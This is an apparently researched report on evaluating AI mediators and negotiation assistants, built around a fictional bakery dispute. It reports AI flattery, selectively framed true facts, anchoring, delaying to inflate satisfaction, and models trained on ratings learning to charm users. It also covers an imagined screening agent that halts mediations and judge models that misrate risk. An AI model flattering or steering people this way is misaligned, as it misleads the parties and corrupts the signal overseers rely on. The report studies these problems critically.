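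This means that a negotiation adviser's client ratings can rise as the chance of a good settlement falls. If Ben's adviser keeps agreeing that Ana has treated him badly, he will think well of the adviser and be less inclined to offer her anything. An AI that prepares both partners for mediation by affirming each one's story could have the same effect on both. Cheng and colleagues studied intentions after a chat rather than settlements, so we still don't know how much such flattery changes the terms people sign.

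These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since had time to work on the problem. But developers still use people's ratings in training, and a model that learns what users like will tend to learn flattery unless someone deliberately prevents it.

Users' ratings of real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them by distorting their beliefs about reality, their value judgements or their actions. When there were signs that the AI had actually distorted a user's value judgements or actions, ratings were well below average, and the users often expressed regret. The troubling exception was that ratings stayed above average when users had come to hold distorted beliefs.

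The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people can regret something they did but not a false belief they still hold. If an assistant talks Ben into signing on a bad evening, he may realise it within a week. If it convinces him that a court would have given him nothing, he could stay grateful for years. Time to reflect would help him in the first case, but in the second he would need someone to correct the facts.

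### Expectations, anchors and easy victories

People judge an outcome partly against what they expected, so an assistant can please them by lowering their expectations. It can tell Ana to prepare for 40 points and then present her with 50. Helping her aim higher can have the opposite effect. Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators who focused on their aspirations got better results but were less satisfied with them. A company that compared two advisers by client satisfaction could therefore choose the one whose clients got less.

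According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move*, people who receive an opening offer become anchored to it, so a higher first demand tends to produce a higher final price. An AI mediator often decides which number a party sees first. If it starts by showing Ana a draft with instalments of 3,600 a month and lowers them to 3,000 an hour later, she may feel relieved and grateful even though she still can't afford them. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), simulated buyers who faced a high opening price paid more yet were often more satisfied, which would be worth testing on people.

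An assistant could even raise satisfaction by wasting time. *Relief versus Regret* (Kray and Gelfand, 2009) builds on earlier findings that negotiators are less satisfied when the other side accepts their first offer. Suppose Ben proposes instalments of 2,400, which Ana's delegate could accept immediately. If it does, Ben may wonder whether he should have asked for more. If it haggles for two days before accepting, he gets the same 2,400 but feels that he has won. Training a delegate on the other side's ratings as well as its own client's would reward this kind of delay.

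None of these methods requires the assistant to say anything false. Neither does one-sided framing, in which it chooses which true things to mention. It could summarise the 130-point deal for Ben in two ways:

- You receive the cash and the name, which you rated at 80 points out of 100. Going to court would have been worth about 35.
- You receive the name now, and the cash in instalments of 3,000 a month from a shop that clears 2,500. The draft doesn't mention that you founded the bakery.

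Every statement in both summaries is accurate, but Ben would probably sign after reading the first and ask questions after reading the second. An assistant rewarded for signatures would learn to write summaries like the first, even if nobody at the company intended it to mislead anyone.

Flattery and one-sided framing may often occur together. Cheng and colleagues found that their flattering AI's responses were less likely than the other version's to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. An adviser that focuses only on Ben is unlikely to tell him about the state of Ana's accounts.

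### How much a high rating can reveal

Ratings can still carry some information, and how much depends on how often people are satisfied with bad settlements. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 settlements, and the parties would endorse 700 of them on reflection. Suppose also that people are satisfied at signing with 95% of those 700 and 80% of the other 300. These invented figures assume a real but fairly weak connection between satisfaction and quality.

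| | Would endorse | Would not endorse | Share they would endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied at signing | 665 | 240 | 73% |
| Dissatisfied at signing | 35 | 60 | 37% |

Before the survey, there was a 70% chance that the parties would endorse any given settlement. A high rating raises that only to 73%, whereas a low rating cuts it to 37%. Low ratings are therefore much more informative than high ones. A company with a limited budget for checking settlements should start with the 95 that received low ratings, though this would still miss 240 of the 300 that the parties would not endorse.

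Now suppose the developer trains the assistant on these ratings, and it learns to charm people. The terms don't change, but people are now satisfied with 95% of the bad settlements as well. Overall satisfaction rises from 90.5% to 95%, which the developer can truthfully advertise as an improvement. But satisfied and dissatisfied parties now have the same 70% chance of holding a settlement they would endorse, so the survey no longer provides any information about which settlements are good.

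## How human mediators find agreements that are valid but hollow

A mediator who asks what the bakery earns could find out in a minute that Ana will be 500 short every month, which a satisfaction survey won't reveal. Careful mediators try to learn whether an agreement is likely to work before the parties sign it. Their questions are a good model for an AI assistant that has to spot hollow agreements, although researchers have hardly tested how often the questions succeed.

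### Questions for Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben bring the 130-point deal to a human mediator the evening before they sign. The mediator has the draft and both point sheets, but doesn't know that Ana can't afford the instalments or that Ben wants Ana to acknowledge him as the founder.

| Question | Would it reveal that Ana can't pay? | Would it reveal what Ben wants? |
|---|---|---|
| To Ana: could you actually pay this? | If she answers frankly | No |
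| To Ana: what did the shop clear each month last year? | Yes | No |
| To both: what happens if Ana misses a payment? | Perhaps | No |
| To both: does anyone else have to agree? | No | No |
| To each: what would happen if you waited a week? | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| To Ben: what would owning the name do for you? | No | Probably |

Asking Ana whether she can pay is the simplest form of reality testing, but she may say yes and believe it even if she can't, because she wants the shop, it is late and Ben is sitting opposite her. Asking for monthly figures works better because she has to look them up and will probably see the shortfall for herself.

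Ana may be franker in a caucus, where she can admit to a bad winter without giving Ben a reason to doubt her. She might also say that her sister has offered to lend her 6,000. That would cover the shortfall for exactly a year, after which she would owe money to both her sister and Ben.

Mediators normally promise to keep what they hear in a caucus confidential. If Ana admits that she can't pay but won't let the mediator tell Ben, the mediator knows that Ben is about to sign without a fact he needs. A human mediator can urge her to tell him, suggest lower instalments without giving the reason, or refuse to continue. An AI mediator needs a rule for this before it takes its first case. Otherwise it may go on drafting terms despite good evidence that Ana can't meet them.

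The question about a missed payment is useful even if Ana is sure she can pay. Ben may assume he would get the lease back, while Ana assumes she could pay double the following month. Once they discover the draft covers neither possibility, they can agree on a grace period or smaller payments after bad months.

Asking who else has to agree may reveal a new flaw, though it exposes neither of the two we already know about. Many commercial leases require the landlord's consent before one tenant can transfer the premises to another. If the landlord refuses, Ana could owe Ben for a shop she has no right to occupy.

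A mediator can check for pressure by asking what would happen if the partners waited a week. If Ben says his rent is overdue, Ana could pay him a small advance, so he doesn't have to accept the whole deal to get some cash. If he says the assistant told him the offer expires at midnight, the mediator should find out whether that is true.

Ben's wish for acknowledgement is the hardest thing for the mediator to discover, because he may be embarrassed to raise it. A question about the name gives him an opening, but he may say only that it means a lot to him, and the mediator will have to ask again. In Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, the software founder Gary Doernhoefer doubts that a bot could recognise the value, timing and weight of an apology. Even without that skill, an assistant can learn that Ben wants an acknowledgement by asking what would still bother him if he got everything in the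 draft. Judging when Ana should offer it, and whether she means it, is much harder.

### What 21 mediators say they do

For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators for about an hour each. Sixteen were in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates, and their experience ranged from 1 to 38 years. Seventeen used open-ended questions, 13 used caucuses (private meetings with one party) and 11 used reality checks. A small-claims mediator, called Juan in the paper, asks people in caucus, "Could you actually pay this?" Another, Mae, finds that people admit things privately that they would never concede in front of someone they don't trust.

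Much of the work that could catch a hollow agreement takes place outside the session. This "invisible work", as Garcia Ayala and colleagues call it, includes calming people down, chasing them for information and reading up on subjects such as soil analysis or foreign assets. Ivy, who mediates divorces, can spend seven hours drafting an agreement for a couple who will go on owning a house together and decide years later whether to sell it. She compares these agreements to flowcharts. Drafting one forces her to ask what happens at each branch, which helps her check whether the terms will work. Eight of the 21 wanted AI to help with drafting, and this may be where it could help most, because a program can work through many branches without fatigue.

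Mediators also improvise, because the roughly 40 hours of training typical for American mediators can't prepare them for everything people bring to a session. Caleb, who works in schools and communities, likes to start with private meetings because the stated complaint may hide another. His example is a person who asks for the temperature to be turned down but is really upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia. Like the founding in the bakery example, the uncle wouldn't appear on any list of issues.

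Even an experienced mediator can miss abuse between the parties. Ivy, who has mediated for 23 years, thought one half-hour session had gone quite well until the husband sent her a message saying that his wife was verbally abusive and that they couldn't do this together. Ivy says she would not have known without the message. An AI assistant that judged the session by its tone would probably have missed the abuse too. An assistant should therefore give each party a private way to contact it, or a person who works with it, after the session ends.

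Mediators can also suspect a problem where the party sees none. One divorce mediator described clients who knowingly give up things they could win in court because they want to leave a violent marriage sooner. Such a settlement looks like a bad bargain made under pressure. The pressure is real, but a client who understands what she is giving up may still think leaving quickly is worth it, whether or not the terms are just.

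To explore such cases, Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined an AI agent that would screen couples for signs of violence and stop the mediation when the risk looked high. They concluded that stopping could block the client's quickest way out. The agent could also misjudge people, because an abuser may seem calm and reasonable while a traumatised victim seems incoherent. They suggest that an AI would do better to show a human mediator any evidence of coercion and let the mediator decide.

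Interviews are better evidence of what mediators worry about than of what they do. *What works in alternative dispute resolution* cites a review of 27 studies of civil mediation, which found that in up to a third of cases, mediators who called themselves facilitative had assessed each side's case, predicted the outcome or suggested terms. Observing sessions directly avoids this problem, but a mediator who has often worked with observers in the room argues in Kluwer Mediation Blog's *More on Field Based Mediation Research* (2019) that their presence changes what happens.

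### Settling the case or solving the problem

*The Settlement-Orientation vs. the Problem-Solving Style in Custody Mediation* (Kressel, Frontera and colleagues, 1994) comes closer than most research to studying hollow agreements. It identifies two styles of mediation in disputes over child custody and visits. Settlement-oriented mediators tried to get an agreement regardless of its quality, and often left the reasons for the conflict unaddressed. Problem-solving mediators looked for the attitudes and behaviour fuelling the conflict, and could then offer parents more considered proposals.

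Suppose two parents argue about weekends because the father always brings their son home two hours late. A settlement-oriented mediator might get them to agree on alternate weekends, but the father could still bring him home late every time. A problem-solving mediator would ask what happens on Sunday evenings, so that the agreement could address the lateness.

Problem-solving mediators were more likely to get favourable outcomes, and their agreements tended to last longer. Settlement-oriented mediators, who ignored the causes of a dispute in order to reach a deal, did best when there was little conflict, but their style made settlement less likely when there was a lot. Mediators' style may not fully explain the results, since they can look into causes more easily with parents who are willing to discuss them.

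Ana and Ben are fairly civil with each other, so a settlement-oriented mediator would probably get their signatures quickly. This raises the risk of a hollow agreement, because nothing in the session would prompt the mediator to look further. An assistant that asks hard questions only when the parties argue would not ask Ana and Ben those questions.

### Small claims and custody in Maryland

Lorig Charkoudian of Community Mediation Maryland led two studies for the state's courts that connected what mediators did with what happened months later. For the Maryland Judiciary's *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), observers watched 116 small-claims and similar cases with 269 participants. Most were mediations, but some were settlement conferences. The observers sorted each of the mediator's actions into one of 16 categories, and the researchers calculated each category's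 share of the total. The researchers also surveyed participants before and after the session, telephoned them a few months later and checked court records after a year.

The researchers then grouped actions that tended to occur together. One group, which they call eliciting, consists mainly of asking the parties for solutions, summarising those solutions and asking how they might work. Eliciting was the only approach that made agreement more likely, and cases with more of it were also less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year. When mediators offered more of their own opinions, solutions and legal assessments, participants were less likely to report months later that the outcome was working well.

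The results for caucuses were worse. Participants who spent more of the session in caucus were more likely to report that the mediator had pressured them and kept issues from coming out, which is the opposite of what the interviewed mediators use caucuses for. Their cases were also more likely to return to court.

However, this effect on returns to court is suspiciously large. The statistical model gives caucus time a coefficient of 5.80, with the time measured as a share of the session. If the share rises by ten percentage points, the odds of returning to court are multiplied by

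*e^(5.80 × 0.10) ≈ 1.8*

The average session lasted about 53 minutes, so ten percentage points is roughly five minutes. By this estimate, another five minutes in caucus would raise a case's chance of returning to court from 35% to 49%. It seems unlikely that five minutes of private conversation could have such a large effect. Mediators may have used caucuses more in cases that were already going badly, and the adjustment for signs of hostility may not have captured all of it. The estimate is also very imprecise because the model has 21 explanatory variables and only 97 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 2.8 times the odds.

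The benefit of eliciting is uncertain for the same reasons. The telephone interviews reached only 114 of the 269 participants. Only 57 of the 116 cases ended in agreement, so some returns to court probably involved unpaid judgments rather than broken settlements. *What Difference Does ADR Make*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, found that small claims settled through mediation or a similar process were less likely to return for enforcement than cases that went to trial.

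One of the headings covered requests for a reaction to a proposal, including questions close to reality testing, such as whether the agreed terms would take care of the situation. It accounted for only about 2% of what mediators did, and the analysis combined it with asking for ideas and summarising them. We therefore can't tell whether checking the terms made them last, or whether people are better at keeping promises they thought of themselves.

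In the custody study, the Maryland Judiciary's *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016), observers watched 135 cases with 270 participants at programmes in three counties. Mediators who more often reflected parents' feelings and interests back to them were less likely to get an agreement, but the agreements they did get were more closely tailored to the family. Six months later, the parents were also more likely to believe that they could discuss their concerns and work as a team. A court that ranked its mediators by settlement rate would discourage this kind of listening, which might reveal what a parent like Ben wants.

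Combining listening with eliciting had a positive overall effect on agreement. More directive mediators enforced rules of behaviour, explained one parent to the other and sometimes argued for one parent's ideas. Parents who experienced more of this directive approach were more likely to file hostile motions in court over the next twelve months, according to the study's summary, Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*.

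In the custody cases, parents who spent more time in caucuses thought better of the mediator but felt more hopeless about the situation and less able to work with each other. Their ratings of the mediator alone would not have shown these negative feelings. The researchers found no long-term effect of caucus time in these cases, which is another reason to be cautious about the small-claims result.

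### Forty-seven studies and no reliable technique

The American Bar Association set up a task force on mediators' techniques in 2013. *How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes* (Wissler and Weiner, 2017) explains that mediators' claims about the best techniques often rest on anecdotes and untested beliefs. The task force found 47 studies with usable evidence on how mediators' actions affected results. The studies ranged from divorces to labour negotiations, and five were simulations.

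Wissler (2017), in *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*, sorted mediators' actions into seven categories and found that none had the same effect in every study. For most combinations of action and outcome, at least half the studies found no effect. Eliciting the parties' own solutions had the best record, since it generally raised settlement rates and no study reported harm.

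The effect of a caucus also depended on its purpose. When mediators met the parties privately before the mediation to build trust, more cases settled and the parties had less conflict afterwards. When mediators used these meetings to persuade them to accept proposals, the meetings either made no difference or did harm. An AI mediator that interviews Ben privately should therefore be careful about using the interview to persuade him to accept a draft.

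This research has very little direct evidence on whether mediators can detect a hollow agreement. The great majority of the task force's studies recorded whether the dispute settled, and only a few looked at whether the settlement lasted. Reality testing is not one of the seven categories, although some studies may have counted it under another category. Neither Kressel and colleagues nor the Maryland researchers gave mediators a flawed draft to see how many noticed the flaw. Court records could eventually have shown Ana's missed payments, but Ben's disappointment might never lead to a court case.

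### When reality testing becomes pressure

The Allens' mediator justified his repeated warnings about trial as a duty to point out the risks, and other mediators could defend similar behaviour as reality testing. Wissler found that pressing the parties sometimes raised settlement rates and sometimes lowered them. In virtually all the studies that measured the parties' views, pressure or criticism from the mediator either made no difference or left the parties thinking worse of the mediator, the process and the outcome.

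Repetition is one sign that a question has become pressure. Another is that the mediator questions only one of the party's hopes. Ana may be too optimistic about both court and the bakery, but a mediator who wants a settlement has an incentive to question her only about court. An evaluator could check for this by comparing how many of an assistant's questions were about what could go wrong in court with how many were about what could go wrong with the deal.

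Some people need to hear that their case is weak, including the clients described in Law360 who arrive with unrealistic expectations from a chatbot. Sophie, a divorce mediator in the study by Garcia Ayala and colleagues, feels unable to tell people that they are overestimating their chances, but thinks an AI could give them a probability. This could work if the AI explained its assumptions and told people just as readily when an offer was too low. But if mediators shouldn't press people with predictions, they shouldn't use an AI to do it either. People may also defer to a percentage more readily than to a mediator's opinion.

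Lina, a business mediator, described a case in which an AI suggested a settlement figure that anchored the negotiation and stalled progress. An AI mediator could reduce this risk by asking each side for its own estimate first and by giving a range instead of a single number.

Mediators sometimes push for a fairer deal rather than a quicker one. When a husband wanted his wife to get nothing, Stephen, another of the 21 mediators, pressed him until the couple reached terms Stephen considered fair. Critics who want just terms would approve, but the husband may have agreed only because Stephen kept pressing him. We don't know whether he later endorsed the terms.

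### An AI that agreed too often

Some AI assistants have the opposite fault and don't challenge people enough. Bergen and Kraus tested this in the preparation before a mediation, when a mediator talks to each party alone. Human mediators often skip this stage. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive communication with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

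In the first experiment, 38 students each imagined a disagreement with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared with an AI and 18 with a professional mediator, in conversations of eight to ten minutes. The AI consisted of four programs, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. One estimated what the student wanted and felt, one held the conversation, one reviewed each message before the student saw it, and one wrote a summary for a human mediator.

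The AI did as well as the human mediators in many ways. Students in both groups came to trust their mediator more and felt more confident that the negotiation would turn out well for everyone. The AI's estimates of what the students wanted were more accurate, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

But 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages, and students often commented that the AI was too positive. The students also rated how important each issue was to them, on a five-point scale, before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 among those who talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 among those who talked to a human.

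Bergen and Kraus then changed the AI's instructions, telling it to affirm people less, challenge vague answers, and ask how a roommate might see things differently. They also told it to test students' hopes by asking how likely they were to succeed and what the backup plan was. Another 22 students tried this version.

| | Original AI | Human mediators | Revised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 18 | 22 |
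| Messages that affirmed the student | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Change in importance of the issues | +0.20 | −0.36 | Not reported |
| Change in trust in the mediator | +0.67 | +0.64 | +0.41 (not significant) |
| Change in confidence about negotiating | +0.34 (not significant) | +0.91 | +0.73 |

The share of affirming messages fell by more than half, to slightly below the human mediators' level. So a developer can make an assistant much less agreeable just by changing its instructions. The smaller gain in trust could be due to chance, since there were only 22 students, but it fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trust a flattering AI more.

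In the first experiment, the reviewing program rejected only 2.6% of messages, because an encouraging remark is usually harmless by itself. The problem was the number of such remarks. With stricter criteria, the program intervened on 22.2% of messages. Bergen and Kraus recommend monitoring whole sessions as well as single messages. A reviewer that read Ana's whole conversation could detect that the assistant had praised her plans six times and never asked what the shop earned.

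Bergen and Kraus think the original AI made students more rigid and the human mediators made them more flexible. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and it isn't always good for an issue to become less important to someone. If Ben cares less about the name after talking to a mediator, he may have realised he can do without it, or the mediator may have talked him out of something he will miss. The second experiment has no figures on importance, so we can't tell whether less affirmation made students more flexible. It also had no new comparison group using the original AI, and Bergen and Kraus changed several instructions at once, so we don't know the effect of the reality testing alone.

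None of the 60 students went on to negotiate, so they reached no agreements, and nobody knows whether the revised AI's questions would have prevented a hollow one, since an assistant could stop flattering Ana and still never ask for her accounts.

The AI also talked to only one party, as a human mediator does at this stage. It could learn from Ben that he founded the bakery and from Ana that money is tight, but someone would have to combine the two accounts. Bergen and Kraus leave this to a human mediator, who reads the AI's summaries before the joint session. If Ben's summary records that he wants the name but not why, the mediator will learn no more about the founding from it than from the point sheet.

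## Can simulated parties or outside judges stand in for real parties?

To find out whether people endorse a settlement on reflection, researchers have to find real disputants and question them again weeks or months later. Few tests of AI mediators do this. In most, language models play the disputants, or outsiders judge the mediator's work from a transcript. Both methods are quick and cheap, and neither requires access to confidential mediations. But simulated disputants and outside judges have nothing at stake in the dispute and don't have to live with the terms.

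### AgentMediation

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a simulator built mainly at Tsinghua University. The simulator generated more than 14,000 mediations from 330 real civil disputes, taken from a database that China's Supreme People's Court had released without the mediation dialogues. In each simulation, the parties state their claims, a mediator proposes a solution, and they discuss it for up to five rounds before the mediator writes a final proposal. In the main experiments, one language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays every role.

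Each simulated party accepts the proposal, rejects it, or remains undecided, and the mediation succeeds only if all of them accept. The parties also rate their satisfaction on five levels, which Chen and colleagues convert to a scale from 0 to 100 with "medium" at 50. A judging model reads the whole exchange and uses the same scale to rate how far the parties converged (consensus) and how likely they are to end up in court (litigation risk).

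Before deciding whether to accept, the party reads an instruction not to rush and to "carefully reflect on your true concerns and interests". No time passes, and the party sees no new facts or alternative terms, so its answer still shows acceptance rather than endorsement on reflection.

Chen and colleagues also told the parties which style of behavior to adopt. Collaborating parties, for example, look for a solution that suits everyone, while accommodating parties put the other side's interests ahead of their own. The table gives the results for disputes in which all the parties had the same style.

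| Parties' style | All accepted | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.7 | 75.3 | 19.3 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

Accommodating parties accepted almost as often as collaborating ones and reached almost the same consensus, but they were about eight points less satisfied. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus", outward agreement from people who remain dissatisfied. Ana might settle this way if she mainly wanted the quarrel to end.

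The judging model seems to have missed the problem. Its instructions listed over-accommodation that suppresses a party's core demands as a sign of medium risk, or 50 on the scale. Yet it gave the accommodating parties an average risk of 16.8, the lowest of any group. An evaluator who relied on this judge would have considered their settlements the safest.

The result is weaker evidence about people because the questionnaire's wording nearly determines the answer. It describes "low" satisfaction as outwardly accepting the result while feeling unsatisfied or regretful, after cooperating mainly to avoid conflict. A model instructed to put others first could easily choose that description because it resembles the instructions. The gap in satisfaction between accommodating and collaborating parties also depends on the model, and was only about three points with GLM-4-Plus. Switching to GLM-4-Plus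 raised the satisfaction of parties with no assigned style by 12 points, more than the gap that Chen and colleagues were trying to explain.

Legal experts wrote their own versions of the simulated mediations in 20 disputes, and experts then compared the two versions on 18 aspects, such as whether the solution was feasible. Most comparisons were ties. However, the human versions were reconstructions rather than recordings, so the ties show only that the simulations resemble what lawyers think a mediation looks like.

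Other experts rated the transcripts for satisfaction, consensus and litigation risk. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The judging model's kappa with the experts' majority view was 0.67 for litigation risk, 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts agreed no better with one another about satisfaction, at 0.34, which suggests that even trained people can't reliably tell from a transcript how satisfied someone else is.

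### The shepherd's share

One sample mediation shows how a simulated party can overlook something that a real one would probably notice. A shepherd lost 34 sheep, worth 50,000 yuan, after a friend who was minding them let them eat a neighbour's contaminated corn. Partway through, the mediator suggested that the friend pay 45%, the neighbour pay 5,000 yuan and the shepherd bear 15% of the loss himself. In yuan, that is

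*22,500 + 5,000 + 7,500 = 35,000*

which leaves 15,000 of the loss unassigned. The simulated shepherd never asked about it. He went on haggling over the neighbour's payment and offered again to bear 15%. In the final proposal, the friend pays 23,500 and the neighbour 6,500, so the shepherd bears the remaining 20,000, or 40%.

Chen and colleagues present this dialogue to demonstrate the simulator's quality, and it does read naturally. The shepherd talks about his pregnant ewes and vet bills, and concedes reluctantly. But a man whose only income is from sheep would have good reason to check the sums. If simulated parties don't do this, their acceptance can't show that an assistant's terms make sense.

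### ProMediate

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators that decide when to speak. It used six teaching cases from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, which usually take students two or three hours. In the main example, a drug company and a health insurer are deadlocked over a contract for a new drug. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, each with a ranked list of preferences on every topic.

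The researchers tracked consensus throughout the conversation instead of asking the parties whether they accepted the result. After each message, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 inferred the speaker's attitude to any topic the message mentioned. For topics it didn't mention, the speaker's earlier attitude carried over. GPT-4.1 then scored each pair of parties from 0 to 1 on five aspects of agreement: goals, understanding of the problem, terms, tone and way of making decisions. The consensus gain is the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten.

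Liu and colleagues compared having no mediator with two AI mediators. The generic one had simple instructions about when and how to step in. The "socially intelligent" one looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and communication breakdowns, then chose the best of three possible responses.

| Parties' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
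|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74% | 20.13% | 22.59% |
| Avoiding | 17.49% | 14.31% | 13.25% |
| None assigned | 11.36% | 10.93% | 11.39% |
| Competing (hard setting) | 6.83% | 7.01% | 10.65% |

In the hard setting, the socially intelligent mediator achieved a gain of 10.65%, compared with 7.01% for the generic one. The generic mediator was hardly better than having no mediator, and when the parties avoided conflict, both mediators did worse than having no mediator. Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

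Three computer science students who checked GPT-4.1's work judged 83.5% of 200 extracted attitudes correct and agreed with it in 91% of cases about which of two excerpts had more consensus. These results are good evidence that the measure can tell high consensus from low, but weaker evidence that it can detect a difference of 3.6 percentage points, partly because a wrongly extracted attitude stays in the record until the party mentions that topic again.

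Consensus in this sense can also rise even if the terms don't change. Suppose a mediator persuades the parties to be more polite, which raises their tone score by 0.2 and affects nothing else. Tone is one of five aspects, so the overall score rises by 0.04. This gain of four percentage points is larger than the socially intelligent mediator's lead in the hard setting.

A mediator's good question can lower consensus. Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation (.01) between GPT-4.1's ratings of the mediator's messages and the trend in consensus afterwards. Consensus often fell after highly rated messages. They suggest that good mediators sometimes bring hidden disagreements into the open. If a mediator asked Ana how much profit the shop makes each month, she and Ben would have to argue about the instalments, and the consensus score would drop even though the mediator had found the flaw.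 Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 is a poor judge of mediators' messages, although the students' ratings were mostly similar.

### Outsiders who read the mediator's messages

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) was an early test with human judges. The researchers invented 50 four-message disputes, wrote a mediator's reply to each, and had GPT-4o write another. Evaluators who didn't know which reply was which considered GPT-4o's better in 60% of disputes and at least as good in 84%.

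None of the writers or evaluators had trained as mediators, and none were native English speakers, so GPT-4o's fluent prose may have given it an advantage. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that it may be impossible to tell which message is better without observing what happens next, which they could not do because their disputes end before anyone answers the mediator.

In one dispute, one person asks another to delete a picture of them from social media. The human mediator told the other person to delete it because keeping it up without consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which is friendlier and more neutral. The person in the picture might have preferred the mediator's, which clearly said the picture had to come down.

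*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used recorded disputes from KODIS, the collection about the basketball jersey. Each of 106 people read one of 20 disputes and compared an intervention by GPT-4 with one by an untrained person. They preferred GPT-4's by 71 votes to 35 and also rated its timing and reasons more highly. But the buyers and sellers had finished their arguments long before and never saw either message, so the votes can't show whether GPT-4's message would have helped them.

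Hale and colleagues then had untrained people mediate 98 live disputes. The parties settled 81% of the time when the mediator spoke and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators also rated their own help more highly than the buyers and sellers did.

In the half of the disputes where the mediator's timing was closer to what GPT-4o would have chosen, 11% ended without agreement, compared with 29% in the other half. Hale and colleagues see this as a sign that AI could mediate well, but the calmness of some disputes could also explain it. A calm dispute gives any mediator little reason to speak, so an untrained person and GPT-4o would both stay quiet, their timing would match, and the parties would probably settle anyway.

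When Hale and Gratch later tested an AI mediator in live disputes, the human sellers' messages became less negative after it intervened, but it made no clear difference to how often the parties walked away. The onlookers' two-to-one preference did not correspond to a clear advantage for people in a dispute.

### People and models in the same dispute

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) also uses the jersey dispute, to compare real and simulated parties directly. It compares 248 human disputes from KODIS with 250 simulated by each of four models. The researchers gave the simulated parties personalities and priorities drawn to match those of the human participants.

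| Who played both sides | Disputes that ended in a walk-away | Average gap between the two sides' scores |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 13.5 |

A developer who tested a mediator on the Claude parties would find no walk-aways to prevent, while more than half the disputes between the Gemini parties would fail without help. Claude came closest to people on the gap in scores but did not match how often they walk away, so a simulator that matches people on one measure may still fail on another.

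Simulated parties may also follow their instructions too closely. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), more agreeable simulated parties got lower scores with all three models tested. Among the human participants, no personality trait significantly predicted the score, although the study could have missed a small effect. If DeepSeek-V3 shows the same pattern, AgentMediation may exaggerate how much an accommodating style hurts the people who have it.

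The models in this comparison also made proposals from the start and conceded earlier than people, who began by arguing over the facts. Those arguments can be useful to a mediator. For example, a real Ben might complain in his second message that Ana tells everyone the bakery was her idea, but a simulated Ben wouldn't mention it if he went straight to dividing the cash.

Other bargaining studies found similar differences between people and models. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), listening and asking sympathetic questions made up 30% of people's strategies and less than 5% of any model's. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that models accepted most of the offers they received. People and models still ended up with similar total gains, so comparing only the totals would have missed how readily the models accepted. A model's acceptance is weak evidence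 about the terms when it accepts offers this readily.

### Satisfied customers and missing complaints

The largest comparison of real and simulated users comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The same AI agent served these people and 31 simulated customers. The researchers gave each simulated customer a score out of 100 that combined six measures of how closely it resembled people. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

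The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, were rarely confused, and responded to the agent's mistakes by changing their approach rather than complaining. This made the agent look more successful than it was with people. Models also rated the service too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated it by 18% of the scale overall, and overrated how human the agent seemed by 55%. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so the problem may persist as models improve.

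The human customers were also playing roles, with instructions about what they wanted, and they had no money at stake, so the gap could be different for people who might lose a real lease. But an evaluator should expect simulated parties to be easier to interview than Ben and more pleased with the result.

Simulated users can also draw on knowledge that the real user may not have. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) took real conversations in which an AI assistant had either challenged or endorsed the user's position, and had models write the user's next message. Real users objected more after a challenge. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less and often just repeated its request, although another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to the real users. The main simulator's objections depended much more on whether the assistant was wrong, and it even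 corrected the position it was supposed to hold.

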